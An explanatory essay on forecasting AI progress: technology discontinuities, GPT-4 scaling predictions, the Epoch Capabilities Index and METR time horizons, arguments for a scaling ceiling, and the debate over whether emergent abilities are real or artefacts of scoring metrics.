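| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A working cable replaced the one that had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Germany wanted range to frighten Parisians, at the cost of accuracy |
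| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Crossing speed | 351 | Aircraft finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | Over 100 | A valuable crossing and a new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 | New physics, a critical mass and huge investment |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Crossing speed of a weapon | About 500 | A missile needs great speed to fly that far |
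| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 | A new class of materials |

The aircraft case is the most useful for thinking about AI. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane could fly at about 30 miles per hour, roughly as fast as an ocean liner in 1909. Aircraft got faster every year, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until an aircraft could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The record then reflected sixteen years of steady improvement all at once. Someone tracking the speed and range of aircraft could have predicted this jump, but not someone tracking only Atlantic crossings. Similarly, an AI agent might improve steadily at each step of a job but become useful only when it can complete all of them.

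These figures overstate how often technologies jump, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* used a different list of 50 technologies, found 12 with big discontinuities, and guessed that about four would count as large and robust.

Progress also tended to speed up after jumps. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of growth, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a discontinuity. The record temperature for superconductors, for example, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year, then began rising by 5.7. Grace cautions that this observation was quick and needs checking.

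Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a jump of more than ten years of progress. The ratings of the best chess programs rose so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that a program four years ahead of the trend stood out. AlexNet, a 2012 neural network for image recognition, was also only a few years ahead, though the trend before it covered just two years. But ten years is a very high threshold for a field that moves as fast as AI does now, and a jump of two years of progress could matter a great deal.

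### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

Gradualists have more direct evidence from GPT-4, because OpenAI made predictions before it finished training the model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast of the final loss on the company's internal code, which was not part of the training data. The researchers trained smaller models in the same way, using at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a curve to their losses:

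L(C) = aC^b + c

C is the compute, c is the irreducible loss, and a and b are constants. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the GPT-4 run began, without using any results from the run. The forecast was very accurate.

They also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises in Python, this time using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In their formula, the average of −log(pass rate) falls as a power of compute. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a small model solves a problem in 1 percent of its attempts and that each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm. Over three such increases, the pass rate would go from 1 percent to 10, 32 and then 56 percent. The scores rise quickly, but someone who knew the formula could predict them.

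OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

The method works only on problems that every model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. OpenAI's forecast therefore covered only abilities that the smaller models already had in a weak form, and no new kinds of ability. It shows that such abilities can improve predictably over three orders of magnitude, but it doesn't show how many of GPT-4's abilities were of this type.

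Results on another test, Hindsight Neglect, were a clear surprise. In this task, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given its odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had become worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster who extended the earlier scores would have predicted a further decline instead of an improvement.

Scores on multiple-choice tests are especially hard to forecast, and *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) attributes this to the wrong answers. A model may give the correct option a higher probability than before and still choose another option whose probability has risen more. To predict the score, a researcher therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too.

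### How the two main scales work

A single test can't follow progress for long, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets around this by combining many benchmarks. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as the result of a contest between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

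The constant α describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. With α set to 1, a model one unit above that difficulty should score 73 percent, and a model two units above it 88 percent. A program finds the values of C, D and α that best match all the known scores. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take. Epoch AI sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

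METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, built a scale based on how long tasks take people. A METR researcher gives examples in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Picking the file most likely to contain a password takes a few seconds, writing a short script to process a small table of data takes a few minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled internal representations of words takes about eight hours.

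METR pays skilled professionals to do most of its test tasks and averages the times of those who succeed, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It gives each AI model six attempts at every task and fits a curve that relates the model's success to human time. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure refers to how long tasks take people, not how long GPT-5 worked, and it doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do anything a professional does in two hours. The tasks are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and unlike most office work, they have clear instructions and success criteria that a computer can check.

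### Trends and tests for acceleration

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a jump equal to ten years of progress, the minimum AI Impacts used, would be 17 doublings, or a more than 100,000-fold increase.

Growth has since become faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best ECI score began growing 90 percent faster in April 2024, and that METR's horizon began growing 40 percent faster in October of that year. The second change would shorten a seven-month doubling time to about five months.

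The latest part of METR's trend is hard to interpret because the tasks are no longer difficult enough to measure the newest models well. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. As of January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated how long the others take.

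The ECI can still measure improvement among the best models. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, of 11 November 2026 gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, which was ahead of the earlier trend and five points above the previous best, GPT-6 Astra's 169. At 14 points a year, five points are about four months of progress. The record was an acceleration, but it was far smaller than the jumps in the history of technology.

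Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether such changes are more than noise, using four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, in which models write code for unusual machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. They checked how well each curve predicted later results, mainly those from the next six months, and repeated the test as they added data.

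Progress on three of the measures had sped up. Two straight lines fitted the data best across these three, one for reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted almost as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain.

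Progress on WeirdML did not accelerate, and a single straight line fitted the scores best. The benchmark allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers have not focused on in recent training. The data also cover only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so a change would be hard to detect. Still, the result is a reason for caution, because the other three measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning is easiest to use. The growing share of reasoning tests in such indices could also exaggerate the acceleration.

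These results partly support the gradual view. Someone who extended the trends in early 2024 would have correctly predicted that models would keep improving, but would have underestimated the speed by almost half on the ECI. The faster growth coincided with a change in post-training and with longer reasoning, so we can't attribute it to larger pretraining runs. It also resembles the pattern Grace noticed in older technologies, where a jump came with a new rate of progress.

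### Whether a steady index can hide new capabilities

Critics object that a smooth line may reflect the choice of scale more than how AI is progressing. The ECI formula determines how much capability a given rise in score represents, and a different formula could keep the models in the same order but change the distances between them. METR's usual graph also gives an increase in task length from two minutes to four the same height as an increase from eight hours to 16, although only the second might let a company hand over a full day of work to AI.

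How sudden an advance looks can depend on the trend or metric used to judge it. AI Impacts found that the size of the ship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if it extrapolated past ship sizes linearly or exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if it fitted a hyperbola. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 on a simulated bar exam can look modest in points, from 213 to 298 out of 400, but dramatic in percentiles, from about the 10th to about the 90th among human test takers. Some researchers similarly claim that the choice of metric creates emergent abilities.

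A single number can also hide differences between models. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) had earlier given GPT-6 Astra 166 overall, three points below the newsletter's figure, with 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. A high score doesn't guarantee good work outside the tests, either. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of them, including the two at the top of the ECI, met the standard expected of an employee.

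Gradualists can reply that a forecast doesn't need a perfect scale. Once a benchmark has a place on the ECI, a forecast of next year's capability also predicts a score on that benchmark, which anyone can check. Choosing a scale that makes past progress look smooth doesn't ensure that future models will fall on the line. Some evidence doesn't depend on the scale. Epoch AI found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2 eight days after Fable's release, so by this measure no company had pulled far ahead of its rivals.

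This reply is strong for tests that already exist, but it doesn't settle whether a model has gained new kinds of ability. GPT-5 failed all six attempts at about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. If a later model solves those tasks, its time horizon will rise smoothly, whether GPT-5 had no chance at them or would have succeeded once in a hundred attempts. Six attempts are too few to distinguish these two cases.

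## The case that scaling runs into a ceiling

A trend can hold for decades and then end abruptly. Manufacturers raised the clock speed of computer processors until the 2000s, then stopped because further increases cost too much and did little for overall performance. Aircraft stopped getting faster in the 1970s, largely because buyers cared more about fuel efficiency. Nobody could have predicted either ending from the trend alone.

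People who expect something similar for AI make one of three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- Compute will not help: past some size, larger training runs stop producing better models. One larger and clearly better model would count against this.
- Compute alone will not be enough: larger runs keep improving the model, but some important ability stays missing until someone changes the method. Recent progress is weak evidence either way, because developers changed their methods while they added compute.
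- Compute will help too little for its price: the gains are real, but money, chips or energy run out before they add up to anything transformative. To judge this, we need to know what each gain costs and what it is worth.

Most of the best-known sceptics say that compute alone will not be enough, though few think it will not help at all. The philosopher Toby Ord worries mainly about the price.

### No law for new abilities

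Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, wrote in 2024 that they saw almost no chance that scaling alone would lead to AI that could do any economically valuable job as well as a person. They pointed out that scaling laws relate compute to perplexity, while users care about new abilities, for which nobody has found a comparable law. Larger models had kept gaining abilities up to then, but that didn't guarantee the trend would continue.

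Narayanan and Kapoor also suggested why new abilities might stop appearing. If a language model can do only the kinds of task in its training data, more data helps until it covers every kind of task that people have written about. After that, a larger training run would make the model slightly better at predicting text but give it no new abilities. They called the evidence on this incomplete, but leaned towards the sceptical reading.

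The lack of a law is no reason to expect new abilities to stop appearing, either. Training data doesn't have to contain every ability a network learns. A network that has learned the general procedure for addition can do sums that appear nowhere in its data. Natural selection, a far simpler process than a mind, produced human minds. We don't know which harder skills a network could pick up this way, or how large a training run that would take.

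Training data affects how much compute a model needs to learn a skill. A model trained on ordinary web pages learns forum slang and celebrity gossip long before it learns advanced mathematics, because the web has so much more of them. Extra compute improves its mathematics, but more and more slowly. Developers therefore select mathematical texts and computer code, or pay experts to write examples, so that much smaller models can learn the same skills. Some of the progress that people credit to scale came from this choice of data, which supports the claim that compute alone is not enough.

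In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that scaling might already be finished, but by 2026 they had become more optimistic about progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a machine learning conference "We're not AI skeptics" and compared AI's importance to the industrial revolution's. He and Kapoor now stress how slowly institutions adapt, and a growing gap between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones.

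To study that gap, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, so a shortage of compute during the work doesn't explain the failure. Two papers are a very small sample, though, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. Newer models or better software around them might do better.

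Kirgis and colleagues doubt that gains on checkable tasks will lead to explosive progress, because the slowest part of a job limits how fast the whole job can go. For example, if AI makes half of research work a hundred times faster and leaves the other half unchanged, research overall goes only about twice as fast.

### The price of halving the loss

Ord's argument, in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), starts from a scaling law that OpenAI published in 2020, before the Chinchilla law. In that version, loss falls in proportion to a small power of compute:

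L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times more compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, and a thousand times more lowers it by 29 percent. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times more compute, or about a million times more. In OpenAI's chart, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. Two more halvings would take a trillion times more compute, which is the whole increase in Kokotajlo's thought experiment. Ord told 80,000 Hours that by then "probably it's game over".

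Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for every step by the same factor, so each halving of the error still takes a million times more compute than the one before. But Ord cites estimates that the compute used in large training runs grew about fourfold a year, while better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year. Together, these trends multiply effective compute by 12 each year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about five and a half years, so the requirement is extreme but not obviously out of reach if growth continues.

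In the 2022 fit of the Chinchilla law, the best possible loss at GPT-3's compute is 1.956. No amount of compute could halve that, because half is 0.978, far below the irreducible loss of 1.69. No predictor of any kind could remove the irreducible part, so it seems fairer to ask how fast the rest, the reducible loss, shrinks. It halves with about 90 times more compute.

Loss is also a logarithm, which makes large improvements look small. When the loss on OpenAI's chart fell from 6 to 3, perplexity fell from about 400 to 20.

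Neither scale measures what an improvement is worth, and Ord accepts that practical value may grow much faster than these measures of quality. People easily noticed the improvements from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If AI could eventually do more than half of all human work, even an enormous training run might pay for itself. A model that could improve its own methods might also make the next gains cheaper.

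In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a reader put this to Ord, citing OpenAI, whose compute and revenue had both roughly tripled each year. Ord doubted that the compute had caused the revenue. For tripled compute to triple revenue every year, revenue would have to stay almost exactly proportional to compute, even as developers changed how they used that compute. He thought it more likely that growing revenue let OpenAI buy more compute. His criticism of the figures seems right, but it doesn't settle how much value a given fall in loss creates.

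In the same February 2026 discussion, Ord predicted that scaling would contribute about half as much to progress as it had since 2020. He thought that gains from pretraining were slowing and that gains from reinforcement learning would follow. In reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps before it receives a single score, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction at every token. Ord estimates that this cuts the information a model can learn per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million. He didn't rule out that developers would find a new kind of scaling to replace these two.

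Ord expected perhaps a slight slowdown in 2026 and an appreciable one from 2027. The slight slowdown doesn't seem to have happened. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported on models' abilities in AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and Claude Fable 5.2's record on the ECI that month was ahead of the earlier trend. The more important prediction, for 2027 and later, is still open.

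His argument also allows for large changes. In July 2026 he told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that his median date for transformative AI was 2038, but that he couldn't rule out its arrival in nine months. He said much depended on whether AI research is mostly "hill climbing", which means making small changes to existing designs and keeping the ones that work.

### Learning from less data

People learn language from far less text than models do. A child who hears and reads 20,000 words a day takes in about 110 million words over 15 years. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly two thousand times as much text, and many later models used more. This inefficiency would matter less if text were unlimited, but developers may run short of it. The inefficiency also makes it harder to teach a model skills for which few examples exist.

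Larger models learn more from each token, so more compute can partly make up for scarce data, but the Chinchilla formula implies a limit. Compared with the model the formula recommends at GPT-3's compute, one with ten times as many parameters would reach the same loss with a little over a quarter of the data, but even an infinitely large one would need more than a tenth. If the formula holds that far, size alone can't close a gap in data of a thousandfold or more.

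Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024) reviews the usual explanations of the gap and finds none satisfactory. One is that people take in huge amounts of data through their senses, but most of it is repetitive, and people who are blind or deaf often have normal reasoning ability. Another is that children choose what to learn from, yet a child may watch the same video hundreds of times. And no one has found a learning rule in the brain that clearly beats the one used in artificial networks.

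Evolution is another possible explanation for why people learn more easily than AI models. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, a 2025 conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever said evolution could explain why people learn to see and move so easily, since their ancestors needed those skills for millions of years. He thought it was a poor explanation for mathematics and programming, which are too recent, and concluded that people may have a better way of learning. He also said neurons might do more computing than researchers assume, in which case part of the gap between people and models would come from a difference in compute.

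In matched comparisons on narrow tasks, however, neural networks seem to learn about as efficiently as people or animals. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* cites experiments in which models learned from child-sized collections of text, or learned to translate an unfamiliar language from a single grammar book. In another, researchers raised chicks in virtual reality and compared their vision with a neural network's. Most of the extra data may therefore go into general background knowledge, which a model can then use to learn particular things quickly.

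Gwern's own guess is that brains are far larger than they need to be for the data they receive, and that the extra size helps them find general rules instead of memorising. Gwern rates this guess as unlikely to be right, but developers could test it by training very large models briefly on small, varied collections of data. If it worked, they would still need a lot of compute but would have to use it differently.

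The inefficiency also matters less in a model than it would in a person, because a developer pays for the training once and can then run millions of copies, while every child has to learn from scratch.

### Skill and the ability to learn

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough practice. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it already knew and how much practice it had. His test, ARC, consists of puzzles with small coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to another grid. Each puzzle has a new rule, so remembering old answers helps little.

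Sutskever gave Patel a similar example with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are like the first student, and that this is why they can do so well on tests and still make strange mistakes in ordinary work.

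For many purposes, heavily practised skill is enough. A company that needs working software doesn't care how many examples the model saw. Chollet's distinction matters more for work with few precedents, such as starting a new field of research.

In December 2024 an early version of OpenAI's o3 did well on Chollet's puzzles, and he acknowledged that it could adapt to new tasks in a way earlier GPT models could not. He credited a new method, in which the model searches through long chains of reasoning before it answers, and said that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same result. The method was expensive, however. Ord said in the 80,000 Hours interview that a person would solve such a task for under five dollars.

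### Whether text prediction is the wrong goal

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who for years led AI research at Meta, objects to the training task itself. He argues that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world, and that a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as a large language model gets from text. He would prefer to train models on video and similar data to predict what happens next in general terms rather than in every detail. In late 2025 he left Meta to build such systems at his own company.

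LeCun has also argued that small errors add up when a model writes one token at a time. If each token has a 1 percent chance of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37 percent chance of staying on course, and one of 1,000 tokens has almost none. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that the model can't recover is doubtful. Reasoning models often notice and correct their mistakes, and they can reach a right answer after writing many thousands of tokens.

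Experience with robots so far also counts against LeCun's view. According to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, training on robot data had not made models better at other tasks, but models trained on text had helped robots a great deal. LeCun also has to answer Gwern's argument that predicting text very well eventually requires reasoning.

The same essay says that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, although it was far worse than people at most practical tasks. People apparently do better on the tokens that matter most. That claim conflicts with *The Scaling Hypothesis*, where Gwern estimated how much more compute models would need to catch up with human readers. If a small model had already passed people on average loss, matching them was never a good sign of human-level intelligence, and the estimate is of little use as a forecast.

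That supports part of LeCun's argument. But larger text predictors kept getting better at practical tasks, so it doesn't show that further pretraining is useless. Developers also now use post-training, so they no longer rely on prediction alone.

### Sutskever's age of research

Sutskever's doubts attracted attention because he had done so much to make scaling succeed. He told Patel that 2012 to 2020 was an age of research, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies liked scaling because it was a low-risk investment: a known recipe reliably gave a better model. But the data for pretraining is finite, and the scale of training was already very large. He said that the results of another hundredfold increase would certainly be different, but he didn't believe it would transform everything.

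His main worry is that models generalise much worse than people. He gave the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug, and when the user points that out, the model brings back the first. He suspected that developers, perhaps without meaning to, design their reinforcement learning around the tests they want to do well on. If skills from that training carry over poorly to other work, test scores will rise faster than usefulness.

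After the interview, Sutskever clarified that he expected scaling to keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). His remark was about a hundredfold increase in compute, which is only two orders of magnitude, or about the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so we can't infer from it what he would expect from a million times more.

Sutskever pointed out that researchers had tested some of the most important ideas in AI on little hardware. The image recognition network AlexNet ran on two graphics processors, and the first transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, used no more than 64. Patel replied that people adopted the transformer widely only after it had worked at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. He also accepted that much more compute would help anyone trying to build the best possible system.

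New ideas and large computers may matter most in combination. Ord ends *The Scaling Paradox* by noting that the human mind shows that much more efficient learning is possible. If someone found a method with better returns to scale, companies could immediately run it in the data centres they had already built, and he thinks capabilities might then jump suddenly.

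## Whether abilities appear suddenly or only seem to

The case for gradual growth depends on small models showing weak forms of the abilities that large ones will have. If an ability can be missing from every model up to some size and then appear, even close study of those models could give researchers no warning. Such jumps would also weaken the case for a ceiling, because a skill that today's models lack might only need more compute. Since 2022, researchers have disagreed about whether these jumps happen or only seem to because of how tests are scored.

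### Skills that small models seemed to lack

The best-known example of an ability that seems to appear suddenly is adding three-digit numbers. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares GPT-3 models of different sizes. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1 percent of the sums right. A model with 13 billion got 8 percent right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80 percent. DeepMind's Gopher models showed a similar jump on the MMLU exam questions. Those with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30 percent (guessing would get 25), and the full model scored 60.

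Loss fell smoothly over the same range of sizes. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to forecasting, where a season's average is easier to predict than the weather on a single day.

The gap in the arithmetic scores also depends on which models OpenAI trained. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, the second-largest model had 13 billion parameters and the largest had about thirteen times as many, with no scores in between. The 13-billion-parameter model already solved about half of all two-digit additions and subtractions, so someone who had looked at those results might have guessed that larger models would solve longer problems.

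In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues collected many more cases and called these abilities emergent. On a chart of score against compute, the score stays near the level of guessing and then rises well above it. Many of the cases came from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that researchers contributed. Wei also published a list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models* (2022).

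One of their examples is TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to draw false answers from GPT-3. Small Gopher models did no better than guessing, but the largest, trained with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, scored more than 20 percent above chance. Another is Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 failed at it when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the network's design was the problem and suggested one that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the usual design and did better than guessing when trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute.

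Wei and colleagues did not think each ability has a fixed threshold. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, GPT-3 scored near chance, while a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters did better even though it was smaller and trained with less compute. They suggested the reason might be better training data, with more code and more languages. At first, training models to follow instructions also seemed to help only those with about 100 billion parameters and to harm those with 8 billion or fewer. Another team soon made it work on a model with 11 billion.

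### How all-or-nothing scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the scoring method researchers choose. Arithmetic tests usually count an answer as right only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of n tokens right with probability pⁿ. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives the following probabilities.

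| Chance of getting each token right | Loss per token | Wrong tokens per answer | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 80% | 0.22 | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose these are four models of increasing size. A researcher who counts wrong tokens sees errors fall from five to two between the first model and the second, while one who counts perfect answers sees the score start near zero and then climb to 90 percent. If the test has only 100 questions, the first model will most likely get none right and appear to lack the ability completely.

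The same argument can start from a scaling law. If the loss on each token falls as a power of model size, then

chance that the whole answer is right = e^(−n × loss per token)

The formula multiplies the loss by the length of the answer, so a longer answer needs a larger model before its score rises above zero, even though the loss doesn't change suddenly. The formula assumes that errors are independent. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't, but the formula's curves look much like the published jumps.

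Multiple-choice tests have a different kind of step. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the right one a probability of 10 percent while a larger model gives it 49 percent. Both pick the wrong option and score nothing, but a model that reaches 51 percent earns full marks. The score on a whole test jumps this way only if models pass 50 percent on many questions at about the same size.

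### Tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues asked four GPT-3 models, with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When they counted only perfect answers, the ability to produce the longer answers seemed to appear suddenly. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct an answer. On that score, the models improved smoothly with size.

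The researchers also kept the all-or-nothing score and asked many more questions. Every model, including the smallest, now did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. The small models therefore already had these abilities, at a rate too low for a short test to detect, so the abilities were not new in kind when they showed up in larger models.

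For other companies' models, the team had to rely mostly on published results. BIG-Bench tasks used 39 preferred scoring methods between them, and possible jumps appeared under at most five. Over 92 percent of the emergent abilities on Wei's list appeared under two methods, one for exact matches and one for multiple-choice questions. That figure is weaker evidence if most BIG-Bench tasks use those two methods anyway. The team could check more directly with LaMDA, a Google model whose outputs were public. Its jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when the team used the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the right answer.

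Chance may also explain some apparent jumps. About 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 families of models make some 88,000 combinations, and a few would look like jumps even if no ability had appeared suddenly.

Finally, the team created jumps on purpose in image networks, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. Larger networks reconstructed small photographs with steadily less error. But when the researchers counted only the reconstructions whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

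Schaeffer told Stanford HAI, an AI institute at the team's university, that there was no evidence of a whole "greater than the sum of its parts". But the paper itself states that language models might still have emergent abilities.

### Whether the smoother score is the right one

A person who needs a sum usually needs every digit to be right, since one wrong digit makes an invoice wrong, just as one wrong character can stop a program from running. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best way to score a model depends on what people want. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the similar point that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task.

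The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that token edit distance rewards answers that look similar to the right one over answers that are nearly right. If the right answer is 1000 and each digit is a token, 9000 needs one correction and 999 needs four, although 999 is much closer. The survey also reports that performance on some tasks, such as modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table, still jumps when a different score is used.

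The survey also criticises the formula Schaeffer and colleagues used to look for jumps in BIG-Bench. The formula divides the range of the scores by the median step from one model to the next. Four models with scores of 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent have a range of 85 points and a median step of 10, which gives 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, but most people would call the last step a jump.

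On long tasks, a smooth improvement can be almost the same as a new ability. Suppose a proof takes 500 tokens and one wrong token ruins it. A model that gets 90 percent of tokens right would need more attempts than anyone could ever make. At 98 percent, it would succeed about once in 24,000 attempts, and at 99.9 percent, it would succeed in 61 percent of them. The later model's ability would be new in kind, even if accuracy per token had risen steadily. These figures, like LeCun's for accumulating errors, ignore a model's ability to recover from mistakes, but they show that the metric argument doesn't rule out large practical changes.

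A score that improves smoothly also may not be enough to predict when an ability will appear. Wei and colleagues measured loss on the correct answers for six of their BIG-Bench tasks and found that it improved even in small models that scored near chance. But they couldn't tell from this the model size at which scores would start to rise. Predicting that requires knowing how loss on a task relates to success at it, and small models that never succeed provide little evidence of this.

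### Abilities that wait for a level of loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss instead of size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and gave the copies 12 tests. When they plotted scores against loss, the scores for all three sizes fell on the same curve. A small model late in training did about as well as a large one early in training if their losses were equal. Another 28 models, trained from scratch on different amounts of text, gave the same result.

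On eight of the tests, which included trivia and reading comprehension, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, models of every size did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, after which their scores began to climb.

Du and colleagues also tested Schaeffer's explanation on the two exams. The probability that models gave to the correct option, a continuous score, stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but they explained why this need not mean the models had learned anything about the questions. With four options, a model that knows nothing does best by giving each a probability of 25 percent, for a Brier score of 0.75 (lower is better). A small model that favours some options without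 good reason scores worse, but can improve to 0.75 just by becoming less confident.

This is good evidence that some thresholds remain when the scoring method changes, but it covers only the exams. The mathematics tests count exact final answers, so the argument about all-or-nothing scoring could still apply to them. Also, the scores begin to rise at a loss of 2.2, but they do so gradually rather than in a jump.

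The figure of 2.2 applies only to this text and this way of splitting it into tokens. Within one series of models, a developer who knew the threshold for an ability could use a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach it. But researchers found these thresholds by training models that crossed them. Du and colleagues add that there may be no further thresholds at larger scales.

### Luck in training

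Researchers usually train one model of each size, so a jump in ability between two sizes might partly be luck. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. Networks of the same size differed only in their seed, a number that determines a run's random starting parameters and the order of its data.

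At many sizes, some networks had learned a method that worked on longer numbers, others mostly failed, and few were in between. The share that succeeded rose gradually as the networks grew. Suppose, for example, that 10 percent of runs succeed at one size, 40 percent at the next and 90 percent at the one after that. A developer who trains one model of each size will most likely see two failures and then a success, which looks like a jump.

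The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them. Size still mattered, because highly successful runs first appeared at three layers. But most runs didn't succeed until the networks were larger still, so someone who trained one network per size would have overestimated the minimum size needed.

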